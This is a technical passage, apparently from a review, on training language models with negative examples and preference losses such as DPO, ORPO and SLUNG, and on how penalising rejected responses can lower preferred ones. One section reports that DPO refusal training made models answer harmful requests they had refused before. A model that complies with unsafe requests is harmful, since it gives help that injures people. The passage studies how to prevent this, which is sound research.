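*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model constrains the trained model to stay close to its starting point. The weight on a single pair therefore depends only on how much the margin in favour of the corrected response has grown. Suppose the flawed response starts out ahead by 30 units of log-probability. By the time the margin has grown by 29, the weight has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, although the flawed response is still more likely.

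In the RSA pair, DPO treats the three parts of the functions differently:

| Part of the function | Gradient from the corrected version | Gradient from the flawed version | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Up | Down, by the same amount | Cancels exactly |
| Key size | 2048 up | 1024 down | The logit of 2048 rises, that of 1024 falls by as much, and the others stay the same |
| Bracket and return line | Up, after 2048 | Down, after 1024 | Mostly cancels if the model represents the two contexts alike |

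DPO pushes down every token of a rejected response, even a harmless one such as the closing bracket after 1024. The gradients cancel on the prefix that the chosen and rejected responses share, so DPO avoids the main source of spillover in supervised fine-tuning. Training at the other positions can still change the prefix's probability indirectly.

Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely on Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning had made both more likely. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, with a different dataset, DPO made both less likely, a failure that the next section examines.

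#### A penalty without a reference model

ORPO, the method for which Hong and colleagues ran their dialogue pilot, drops the reference model and adds a penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(\text{corrected})}{\text{odds}(\text{flawed})} \right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that long responses do not score lower just for being long. The penalty's gradient gives the flawed response the weight

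$$b = \frac{\lambda \, \delta}{1 - P_{\text{flawed}}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}(\text{corrected}) / \text{odds}(\text{flawed})}$$

The factor δ approaches zero as the corrected response becomes increasingly likely relative to the flawed one. Dividing by 1 − P strengthens the gradient when P is high, not when it is low as Hong and colleagues describe.

Because ORPO averages over tokens, its push against a small flaw weakens slowly as the flaw becomes less likely. Suppose a function has 40 tokens, and every token except the key size has a probability of 95%. If the probability of 2048 rises from 30% to 99% and that of 1024 falls from 60% to 0.5%, $b$ falls from about 9.2λ to 1.2λ, a factor of less than eight. The unlikelihood weight would fall by a factor of about 300. The supervised part of ORPO's loss also keeps raising the probability of the prefix, so ORPO does not remove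 that source of spillover, whereas DPO does.

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Phi-2's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 48.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 50.6% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. The gain in overall quality is large, but a win rate doesn't measure whether any particular flaw became rarer.

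### Likely wrong answers in place of labelled pairs

DPO and ORPO need someone to supply a rejected response for each prompt. Discriminative fine-tuning, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, treats the model's own likely outputs as potential wrong answers. In one version, the loss for a corrected response $y_c$ is

$$L = -\log P(y_c) + \tau \log \sum_{y'} P(y')^{1/\tau}$$

where the sum covers every possible response to the prompt. Its gradient is

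$$\nabla L = -\nabla \log P(y_c) + \sum_{y'} w(y') \, \nabla \log P(y'), \qquad w(y') = \frac{P(y')^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y''} P(y'')^{1/\tau}}$$

If τ = 1, the probabilities in the sum add up to one, so the penalty vanishes and ordinary fine-tuning remains. A τ below one concentrates the penalty on the responses to which the model currently gives the highest probability.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from a few sampled answers. In one experiment, they tried to get worse samples by telling the model it was an unhelpful assistant. They did not check that each sample was wrong, so the method may sometimes penalise a good answer.

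Mistral-7B averaged 61.8 on seven benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning and 62.8 with the discriminative method. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on labelled pairs from the same dataset reached 63.0, so using sampled answers as negatives worked nearly as well as using labelled pairs. But with several other preference losses, models trained on the same negatives scored below plain supervised fine-tuning, one as low as 51.4.

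### Common and rare flaws

The table shows where these penalties work by listing the changes in log-probability after a small step at the divergence token. It uses the two starting points from earlier, one where the model usually writes 1024 and one where it usually passes a variable. In the discriminative column, the three tokens stand in for complete answers, and τ = 0.5. The unlikelihood column includes supervised fine-tuning and uses α = 1. Changes are in units of η, except in the DPO column, where the unit is ηβ/2.

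| Starting probability | Fine-tuning only | With unlikelihood | Discriminative | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048: 30% | +0.86 | +1.52 | +1.03 | +1.30 |
| 1024: 60% | −0.44 | −0.83 | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| 512: 10% | +0.06 | +0.42 | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| | | | | |
| 2048: 5% | +1.72 | +1.68 | +1.84 | +1.00 |
| 1024: 5% | +0.72 | +0.62 | +0.84 | −1.00 |
| variable: 90% | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

When the model usually writes 1024, every method makes it less likely, and the explicit negatives do so faster than fine-tuning alone. When 1024 is rare, only DPO lowers its probability. The unlikelihood penalty is too weak to stop the probability from rising unless α is about 8. The discriminative loss makes the rise slightly worse because nearly all of its penalty falls on the variable, which is the most likely alternative but isn't a flaw.

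So methods that push less against a flaw as it becomes less probable are weakest when training on the corrected behaviour is most likely to reinforce the flaw at the token where the two diverge. DPO pushes a rare flaw down as hard as a common one, but pushing down an unlikely output can move probability to unintended outputs.

Penalising 1024 also makes the even weaker 512-bit key more likely, and its probability rises several times more with an unlikelihood penalty than with fine-tuning alone. Welleck and colleagues note that, in general, with α = 1 the gradient pushes up every other token once the penalised one has more than half of the probability. A list of negatives that includes 1024 should therefore include the other weak key sizes.

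### Why training on good answers alone is slow

Tajwar and colleagues explain the advantage of negatives by comparing two ways of measuring how far a model $p$ is from an ideal target $q$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over responses from the target. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs minimises a form of the reverse divergence, which averages over responses from the model. If each response has its own logit, one gradient step changes the log-probability of a response $y$ by

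$$\text{forward:} \quad \eta \, \big( q(y) - p(y) \big) + \text{constant}$$

$$\text{reverse:} \quad \eta \, p(y) \left[ \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + D(p \,\|\, q) \right] + \text{constant}$$

where $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the reverse divergence itself. The constants are the same for all responses, so they do not affect the margin.

The forward step depends on the plain difference between two probabilities, so it hardly distinguishes a target that tolerates a flaw 1% of the time from one that tolerates it 0.01% of the time. The reverse step depends on their ratio. Suppose the model starts with 2048 at 30%, 1024 at 60% and 512 at 10%:

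| Target probability of each weak key size | Margin gain, forward | Margin gain, reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.27η | 2.11η |
| 0.01% | 1.30η | 3.92η |

A stricter target nearly doubles the reverse step but barely changes the forward step. Both methods would eventually reach the same target in this simple setting, but the difference in step size matters because developers stop training early.

Tajwar and colleagues argue that DPO behaves similarly to methods that minimise the reverse divergence, although it is not one of them. It takes probability from rejected responses and moves it mostly to responses that were already likely, so probability can quickly concentrate on a few good answers.

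They tested this with rewards based on answer length. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO shortened the model's answers much more than fine-tuning on the preferred answers did. When the reward favoured answers of typical length, the two methods worked about equally well. Negative examples should therefore help most when a correction asks for behaviour the model rarely produces. If a model already writes 2048 most of the time, supervised fine-tuning may be enough.

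An artificial problem gave more direct evidence that the penalty itself was responsible. A small model had to choose ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Fine-tuning on the best samples did worse than a contrastive loss similar to DPO, but adding a term that lowered the probability of bad samples, much like unlikelihood, eliminated the difference.

### Negatives that the model writes itself

A model might never write the flawed function found in someone else's repository. Lowering that function's probability then helps only if it also lowers the probability of the model's own version of the flaw. On-policy negatives avoid this problem because the model itself produces them during training, so its most common flaws appear most often among them.

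Welleck and colleagues used an early form of this. After training with the token-level penalty, they let the model write continuations and penalised the words in any sequence it repeated. Each of 1,500 further updates used either this penalty or the earlier loss, chosen at random, and the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 28.3% to 5.8%. The first penalty had applied only to positions in human text, where the model was not yet stuck repeating its own output.

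Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and negative examples each helped, and that combining them helped more than using either alone. In the length experiments, they had the current model write several answers to each prompt, ranked the answers with a reward model and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. Where the reward favoured unusual lengths, the model learned faster and ended with better results than it did with DPO on a fixed dataset.

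#### Learning only from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and removed the correct answers from training altogether. Their models wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and training used only the wrong solutions. It minimised their probability, which changes the logits at each token of a wrong solution in these proportions:

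$$\Delta z_f \propto -p_f (1 - p_f), \qquad \Delta z_j \propto p_f \, p_j \quad (j \neq f)$$

Here $f$ is the token the model wrote. The update moves probability from $f$ to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model falls back on its next-best guess.

In a failed RSA function, the penalty applies to every token, including the harmless import line. But if the model gave a token there a probability of 99%, the factor $p_f(1 - p_f)$ is only about 0.01, compared with 0.24 for a key size of 1024 that it gave 60%. The penalty therefore has little effect on text to which the model assigns high probability, even though nobody has marked where the flaw is.

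At the key size, the logits for 2048 and 512 both rise at first, but the logit for 2048 rises three times as much because 2048 was three times as likely. If functions with 512-bit keys then become more common, a checker that recognises them as weak will mark them as failures too, and training will push them down. Training on a fixed dataset with only 1024-bit negatives cannot make this correction.

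| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH test problems | Correct in one attempt | At least one correct in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |

Penalising failures, without any correct examples, cut the share of wrong answers from 36.8% to 24.3%. Training on successes alone improved single attempts almost as much, but the model could then no longer solve some problems it had previously solved at least once in 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this loss to training on successes concentrating probability on the solutions that happened to be sampled.

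This approach can only promote answers to which the model already gives a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues describe it as refining existing knowledge. For models with a strong starting point, such as Qwen, they recommend a related method that gives successes a tenth of their usual weight. If a model almost never wrote 2048, penalising 1024 would mostly promote some other answer it already tends to give. Teaching it to write 2048 would then require a corrected response.

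#### Near misses

More recent work is about which failures to use. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and uses those solutions as negatives. It cites Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than randomly chosen wrong answers.

The flawed function in the RSA pair is about as near a miss as possible. A random wrong function might use the wrong library or fail to run, and penalising it would teach the model nothing about key sizes. But near misses share most of their text with the correct answer, so penalising the whole response can easily make the correct answer less likely too.

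### Reading a flaw without learning to write it

Developers can also train a model on flawed text without a loss that makes that text less likely. One way is to start each training example with a tag marking it as good or bad, train on both kinds with the ordinary loss, and supply the good tag when the model is in use. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes fine-tuning methods of this kind, which mark the model's mistakes in the training data.

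Training with tags is meant to make the flaw more likely only after the bad tag. Whether it also becomes more likely after the good tag depends on how well the model distinguishes the two tags. Early in training, contexts that differ only in a tag will have similar hidden states, so a step that raises the probability of 1024 after the bad tag will probably raise it after the good one too. The model has to learn the difference from examples with each tag.

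Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that a tagged model still learns to produce the risky text. Someone with access to the model's weights could work out the tags and use the wrong one deliberately. They propose a method called SLUNG, which changes the loss on risky tokens but leaves those tokens in the text:

$$L = -\sum_i \Big[ (1 - l_i) \log p(x_i) + l_i \, f(x_i) \Big]$$

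The label $l_i$ is 1 for a risky token and 0 for any other. In the masked version, $f = 0$, so the risky token contributes no loss. In the unlikelihood version, $f = \log(1 - p(x_i))$. In both versions, the risky tokens remain in the context the model uses to predict the safe text that follows.

#### Names and toxic text

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as risky. They then asked the model questions containing those names.

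| Treatment of names in training | Answers that contained a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the question, so even ordinary training on the names made them rarer. Masking nearly eliminated them without penalising them. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a name was enough to discourage it, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the untrained model had no such incentive either and still wrote names. Training probably taught the model to continue with the safe words that were left unmasked, such as "she", and this habit probably carried over to places where it would otherwise have written a name.

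In their other experiment, they continued OLMo's pretraining on about 4 billion tokens, 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The model's own writing became much more toxic with the ordinary loss but stayed far less toxic with either version of SLUNG. A simple classifier could also detect toxic comments from the model's hidden states more accurately after either version of SLUNG than after ordinary training.

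Masking did not remove the effect completely. In shorter runs, the masked model's output still became more toxic as the researchers increased the amount of toxic text, though much more slowly than with the ordinary loss. The harmless parts of the toxic documents may lead towards toxic text, just as a shared prefix leads towards a flaw.

Unlikelihood made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for masking. The researchers also had to limit it to sentences that were almost certainly toxic, because penalising doubtful ones harmed the model slightly. Labelling errors matter less with masking, since a wrongly masked token only loses some training signal.

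In the flawed RSA function, a mask would cover 1024 and leave the rest of the code as a training target. Training would still raise the probability of the prefix and would not directly affect which key size the model chooses. Masking makes more sense when useful text follows the flaw, such as a reviewer's explanation of why the key is too short.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Training on both a mistake and its correction with the ordinary loss looks like the riskiest option. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this during pretraining in *Physics of Language Models*, using computer-generated maths problems that require a chain of small calculations. The typical error was to start calculating a quantity before its inputs were known. They inserted such errors into the solutions and followed each with a retraction and the right step.

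Even with an error inserted in about half of the steps, the trained models usually wrote correct solutions directly, and they corrected themselves in the rare cases when they went wrong. Ye and colleagues did not need to mask the errors. Within a reasonable range, more errors in the data led to higher accuracy, even though the researchers kept the total number of training tokens fixed and so used fewer problems.

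This is surprising because the loss rewards a model for predicting the errors too. One likely reason is that the errors varied. If half of the steps begin with a mistake, but it can be any of five mistakes, each mistake has a probability of about 10% while the correct step has 50%. A model that outputs its most likely step will then output the correct one.

A security flaw may lack this protection. If every training example first used 1024 and then changed it to 2048, the model would learn that specific mistake and could begin with it every time. Developers who use such data should vary the mistakes and include many examples that are right on the first attempt.

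It also matters when a model sees mistakes and corrections. Ye and colleagues pretrained models only on error-free solutions, then fine-tuned them on mistakes and corrections with LoRA. The models did not become significantly more accurate, whether or not the mistakes were masked. Updating all the weights did improve accuracy, given enough data, but that resembled further pretraining. Teaching a model to detect errors was much easier than teaching it to recover from them, since a very light fine-tune was enough for it to detect errors with over 99% accuracy.

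Whether showing a mistake makes it more common therefore depends on what surrounds it and how the loss treats it. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the correction came immediately after the mistake, and errors stayed rare. Training on toxic text with the ordinary loss and no correction made toxic output more common, as did the fine-tuning on bad medical advice that Epifano studied. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* also cites a 2026 result by Tian and colleagues in which training directly on wrong reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. A model could improve on those and still make more errors on the original problems, so the result is weak evidence that uncorrected mistakes are safe to imitate.

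## When do negative examples lower the corrected response as well?

Penalizing the flawed variant can also make the corrected response less likely, as happened when Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B with DPO. This tends to happen when training on the corrected response would also make the flawed one more likely.

Take the RSA example in which the model passes a variable 90% of the time and writes 2048 or 1024 5% of the time each. If the logits are free parameters, a small step changes the log-probabilities like this:

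| | Push 1024 down | Pull 2048 up | Both, equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | −0.715η | +1.715η | +1.0η |
| 1024 | −1.715η | +0.715η | −1.0η |
| variable | +0.135η | −0.135η | 0 |

The push on its own takes probability from both numbers and gives it to the variable. Adding an equal pull cancels these side effects exactly. With free logits, an equal push and pull always raises the log-probability of the corrected token, by η(1 − p_c + p_f). Here, 2048 would lose probability only if the push were more than about 2.4 times as strong as the pull. DPO weights the two equally, yet in real models it often lowers the probability of the preferred response, because the two responses share parameters.

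### How equal weights can still lower the corrected response

As before, $g_c$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the corrected response's log-probability in proportion to $\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_f \rangle$, and the flawed one's in proportion to $\langle g_c, g_f \rangle - \lVert g_f \rVert^2$. There are three possible outcomes:

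| Inner product of the gradients | Corrected response | Flawed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Above $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls |
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_f \rVert^2$ | Rises | Rises |

The margin improves in every row because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_c - g_f \rVert^2$. This includes the first row, where both responses lose probability. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns about this case.

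The corrected response's probability falls only if its gradient points in a similar direction to the flawed response's gradient and is shorter. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. Unlikely responses and responses with many tokens tend to have long gradients.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured these quantities for Llama 3-8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The inner product was positive in 71.4% of pairs, so making the rejected response less likely would also make the preferred one less likely in those pairs. The inner product was below the squared length of the rejected response's gradient in 81.7% of pairs. In most of the remaining 18%, a plain gradient step on that pair would make both responses more likely, so DPO can itself cause some spillover.

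### The squeezing effect

When the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, some other output must gain. Ren and Sutherland identified the main beneficiary as whatever the model already considered most likely, and named this the squeezing effect. The earlier softmax formula with its sign reversed shows how it works. Pushing down a flawed token $f$ changes the log-probability of any other token $j$ by

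$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta \left( p_j + p_f - \sum_k p_k^2 \right)$$

Penalising a token always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. It lowers the probability of an unlikely alternative if the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models usually do. The effect is strongest when the penalised token is unlikely.

Repeating the push on 1024, with no pull on 2048 and a large η of 1, gives:

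| Steps taken | 2048 | 1024 | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 99.6% |

After three steps, 2048 is about 20 times as likely as 1024, but it has lost more than 90% of its original probability. When the flaw is common, the corrected response can become more likely instead. If 1024 starts at 60% and 2048 at 30%, the first push raises the log-probability of 2048 by 0.44η.

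DPO pulls probability toward the preferred response as well as pushing it away from the rejected one. At the first token where the two responses differ, the push and pull act in the same context. After that token, the contexts differ, so the push on a token in the rejected response has no matching pull at the same position, and probability there moves to the model's most likely continuation. Shared parameters can carry part of that change to the preferred response.

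#### Where the probability went in real runs

Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect by running DPO on their Pythia and Qwen models after supervised fine-tuning. The responses were off-policy, meaning they came from a fixed dataset rather than the model being trained, so many were unlikely to begin with. Every response they tracked became less likely. Preferred responses lost probability more slowly than their paraphrases, which DPO did not directly reinforce, while rejected responses lost it faster than their own paraphrases.

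To find the missing probability, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at every position in each preferred reply. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For a reply of 100 tokens, the typical top choice's probability would have risen from about 32% to 53%. Even the preferred replies had gained less than this during supervised fine-tuning.

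The model was becoming even more likely to produce the outputs it already tended to produce, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. They also found that the probability of the preferred replies fell further when the model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

#### Teaching the rejected response first

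Their remedy seems backwards. They first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected replies, then ran DPO as usual. The rejected replies were no longer unlikely when DPO began, so pushing them down squeezed other responses less. ChatGPT and Claude compared the resulting answers with those of a model that had the ordinary first stage:

| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
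|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, although the two judges disagreed about how much better. Ren and Sutherland justify the first stage by noting that both replies to a question are often reasonable. A function with a security hole is not a reasonable reply, so the first stage would teach the model the vulnerability and rely on DPO to remove it. A win rate for general quality would not show whether DPO had removed it.

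### When "No" turns into "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training. Earlier work attributed this to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the first stage of fine-tuning. To test these explanations, the researchers reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt.

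| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, start to lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

These results are averages over ten runs with different prompts. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer Yes over No, the probability went to other ways of writing "yes", such as the lower-case word. But when OLMo-1B learned to prefer No over Never, some of the probability went to Yes. The same problem appeared in models that had skipped the first stage of fine-tuning.

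Negative examples can lower the corrected response as well because of the geometry of the output embeddings. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $w_c - w_f$, the preferred token's embedding minus the rejected one's, which raises the logit of every token whose embedding points that way. If logits could change independently, raising the preferred token's logit and lowering the rejected one's by the same amount at one position would always make the preferred token more likely.

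Suppose the embeddings have a single coordinate for how positive an answer is, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Moving from Never towards No then also means moving towards Yes. Suppose also, as in the table, that No starts at 85%, Never at 5% and Yes at 10%, and that the embedding term counts twice as much as the hidden-state term.

| Token | Hidden-state term | Embedding term, doubled | Total |
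|---|---|---|---|
| No | +0.20η | −0.30η | −0.10η |
| Never | −1.80η | −2.30η | −4.10η |
| Yes | −0.80η | +3.70η | +2.90η |

In an example with invented numbers, DPO widens the margin between "No" and "Never" while making "Yes" more likely. A theorem for single tokens has the same structure. The preferred token's probability falls faster when its embedding is similar to the rejected token's, and when the embeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

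### Predicting which pairs cause trouble

For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. The researchers' centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the hidden states along each response and compares the sums:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_f \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

$S_c$ is the sum of hidden states for the preferred response, and $S_f$ is the sum for the rejected one. The score is based on the condition for the preferred response's probability to fall, $\langle g_c, g_f \rangle > \lVert g_c \rVert^2$, with hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

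To test it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model they tested, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, preferred responses became more likely.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. Most groups ranked by edit distance showed a rise, and the few falls were small. This is encouraging for corrections that change only a few words, and it also fits the arithmetic of a small edit, where raising the corrected response and lowering the flawed one mostly cancel on the text they share. The result is especially relevant because UltraFeedback contains some near-copies, including a pair Yang and colleagues found in which both answers are "Female."

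CHES would nevertheless flag most small edits. In the RSA pair, the two sums are almost equal, so the score is close to zero, whereas pairs with unrelated hidden states have strongly negative scores. CHES simplifies a theorem in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient by setting every coefficient to one. At the key size, the true coefficient for the push is $\sum_k p_k^2 - p_c - p_f$, which is 0.715 if a variable has most of the probability but −0.44 if 1024 does. A filter based on CHES could therefore discard many harmless small corrections.

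### How refusal training made models comply

The same researchers tested likelihood displacement in safety training, using unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

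Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In these runs, as mentioned earlier, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts, and some requests that had originally received two refusals now got a harmful answer.

The models had written these responses themselves, so on-policy data does not always prevent the problem. But the pairs stayed fixed during training, so the rejected responses would have become less typical of each model as it changed.

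#### What filtering achieved

Pairs with two refusals, or with two harmful answers, generally had higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of matched pair alone lowered the refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate drop again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

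The size of the collapse depends on details of the training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2B-IT with one pass through the data. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 77.0%, compared with 54.8% in the original experiment. Filtering out half of the pairs by CHES score raised the rate to 84.6%, though the original experiment had needed a much stricter filter.

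These results suggest avoiding correction pairs that contrast a polite refusal with a blunt one, since they may teach the model to refuse less. Contrasting a refusal with a harmful answer teaches the intended lesson.

### What each repair changes

Most fixes to DPO weaken the push away from the rejected response relative to the pull toward the preferred one. This protects the preferred response but also brings back spillover, because the push and pull no longer cancel on the shared prefix. At the divergence token in the 5%, 5% and 90% example, the probability of 1024 falls only if the push is at least 42% as strong as the pull.

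| Method | Strength of the push relative to the pull |
|---|---|
| DPO | 100% |
| Added SFT term (weight 1, β = 0.1) | About 5% at first, then less |
| DPOP | 100%, but less while the preferred response is below its starting probability |
| Bounded DPO (λ = 0.5) | 50% at first, 9% when the rejected response is a tenth as likely |
| DPO-Shift (factor 0.95) | 95% |
| Gradient-gated DPO | Close to 100%, but much less when the rejected response is unlikely |
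| Sharpness-aware updates | 100% |

#### Adding a pull or a floor

The simplest fix is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues did for maths problems. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the added term's weight is hard to set. In its loss plots, a weight of 0.1 left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, while 10 pulled the model far from its starting point. A weight of 1 worked better, but the added term then pulls at least ten times as hard as DPO, and its pull stays constant as DPO's fades. With these settings, a rare flaw such as 1024 would initially become more likely, much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

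DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. In a toy problem that Cho and colleagues built, DPOP stopped the preferred response's probability from falling but sometimes hardly raised it, and unrelated responses became more likely instead. On a real 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPOP did make the preferred responses more likely.

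#### Limiting the push

Bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, changes how the loss treats the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \, \pi_\theta + (1 - \lambda) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model. The mixture can't fall below $(1 - \lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so pushing an already unlikely response down further gains little. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of its starting probability.

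| Method | Following instructions, 0.5B model | Following instructions, 7B model | School maths, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| With SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO scores highest in each column, but the gaps are small and each result comes from one training run.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a constant below one. With a factor of 0.95, the perplexity of Llama 3-8B on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. Smaller factors made preferred responses more likely but made the model worse at distinguishing them from rejected ones, and a factor of 0.5 scored below ordinary DPO on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues also tried a factor of 1.05, which gives the rejected term slightly more weight than ordinary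 DPO does, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push only for rejected responses that have become unlikely. Their method, gradient-gated DPO, multiplies the rejected term by

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha (s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ summarises the response's token probabilities, $\tau$ is the threshold below which the gate starts to close and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it does so. In one version $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.10. In the other it is their tenth percentile, with a threshold of 0.005.

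One study compared several methods on Pythia-410M with dialogue data. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the start of preference training. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO adds a term that ties the model's implied rewards to fixed targets.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
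| SFT on both responses first | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the damage to unrelated responses here but did not protect the preferred ones. DPO-Shift helped much less than in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used larger models. Some of this variation comes from DPO itself, whose effect on preferred responses ranged from −11.9 to +1.1 across eight combinations of model and dataset. Gating raised the preferred responses in all eight combinations.

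The gate would probably miss a one-token flaw, though. Suppose the flawed RSA function has 40 tokens, and each one except the key size has a probability of 95%. If training cuts the probability of the key size, 1024, to 0.01%, the geometric mean is still about 0.76, far above the threshold. The tenth percentile would also stay high, because only one of the 40 tokens is unlikely. For small edits, a gate would need to use the probabilities of only the tokens that differ.

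#### Changing the update instead of the loss

Luo and colleagues compute the gradient at a different point and leave the weights alone. Their analysis of a simple classifier shows that negative updates magnify prediction errors fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization counteracts this by shifting the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computing the gradient there and applying it to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues apply the shift only to the last layer's parameters, which adds 2 to 3% to training time.

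In the refusal test on Gemma, this method raised the refusal rate to 81.4%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary DPO. Combined with CHES filtering, it reached 93.2%. The method suits small corrections because the upward and downward updates to a shared prefix still cancel, since both use the same shifted parameters. It also improved general quality in most tests, but a large shift made summaries worse.

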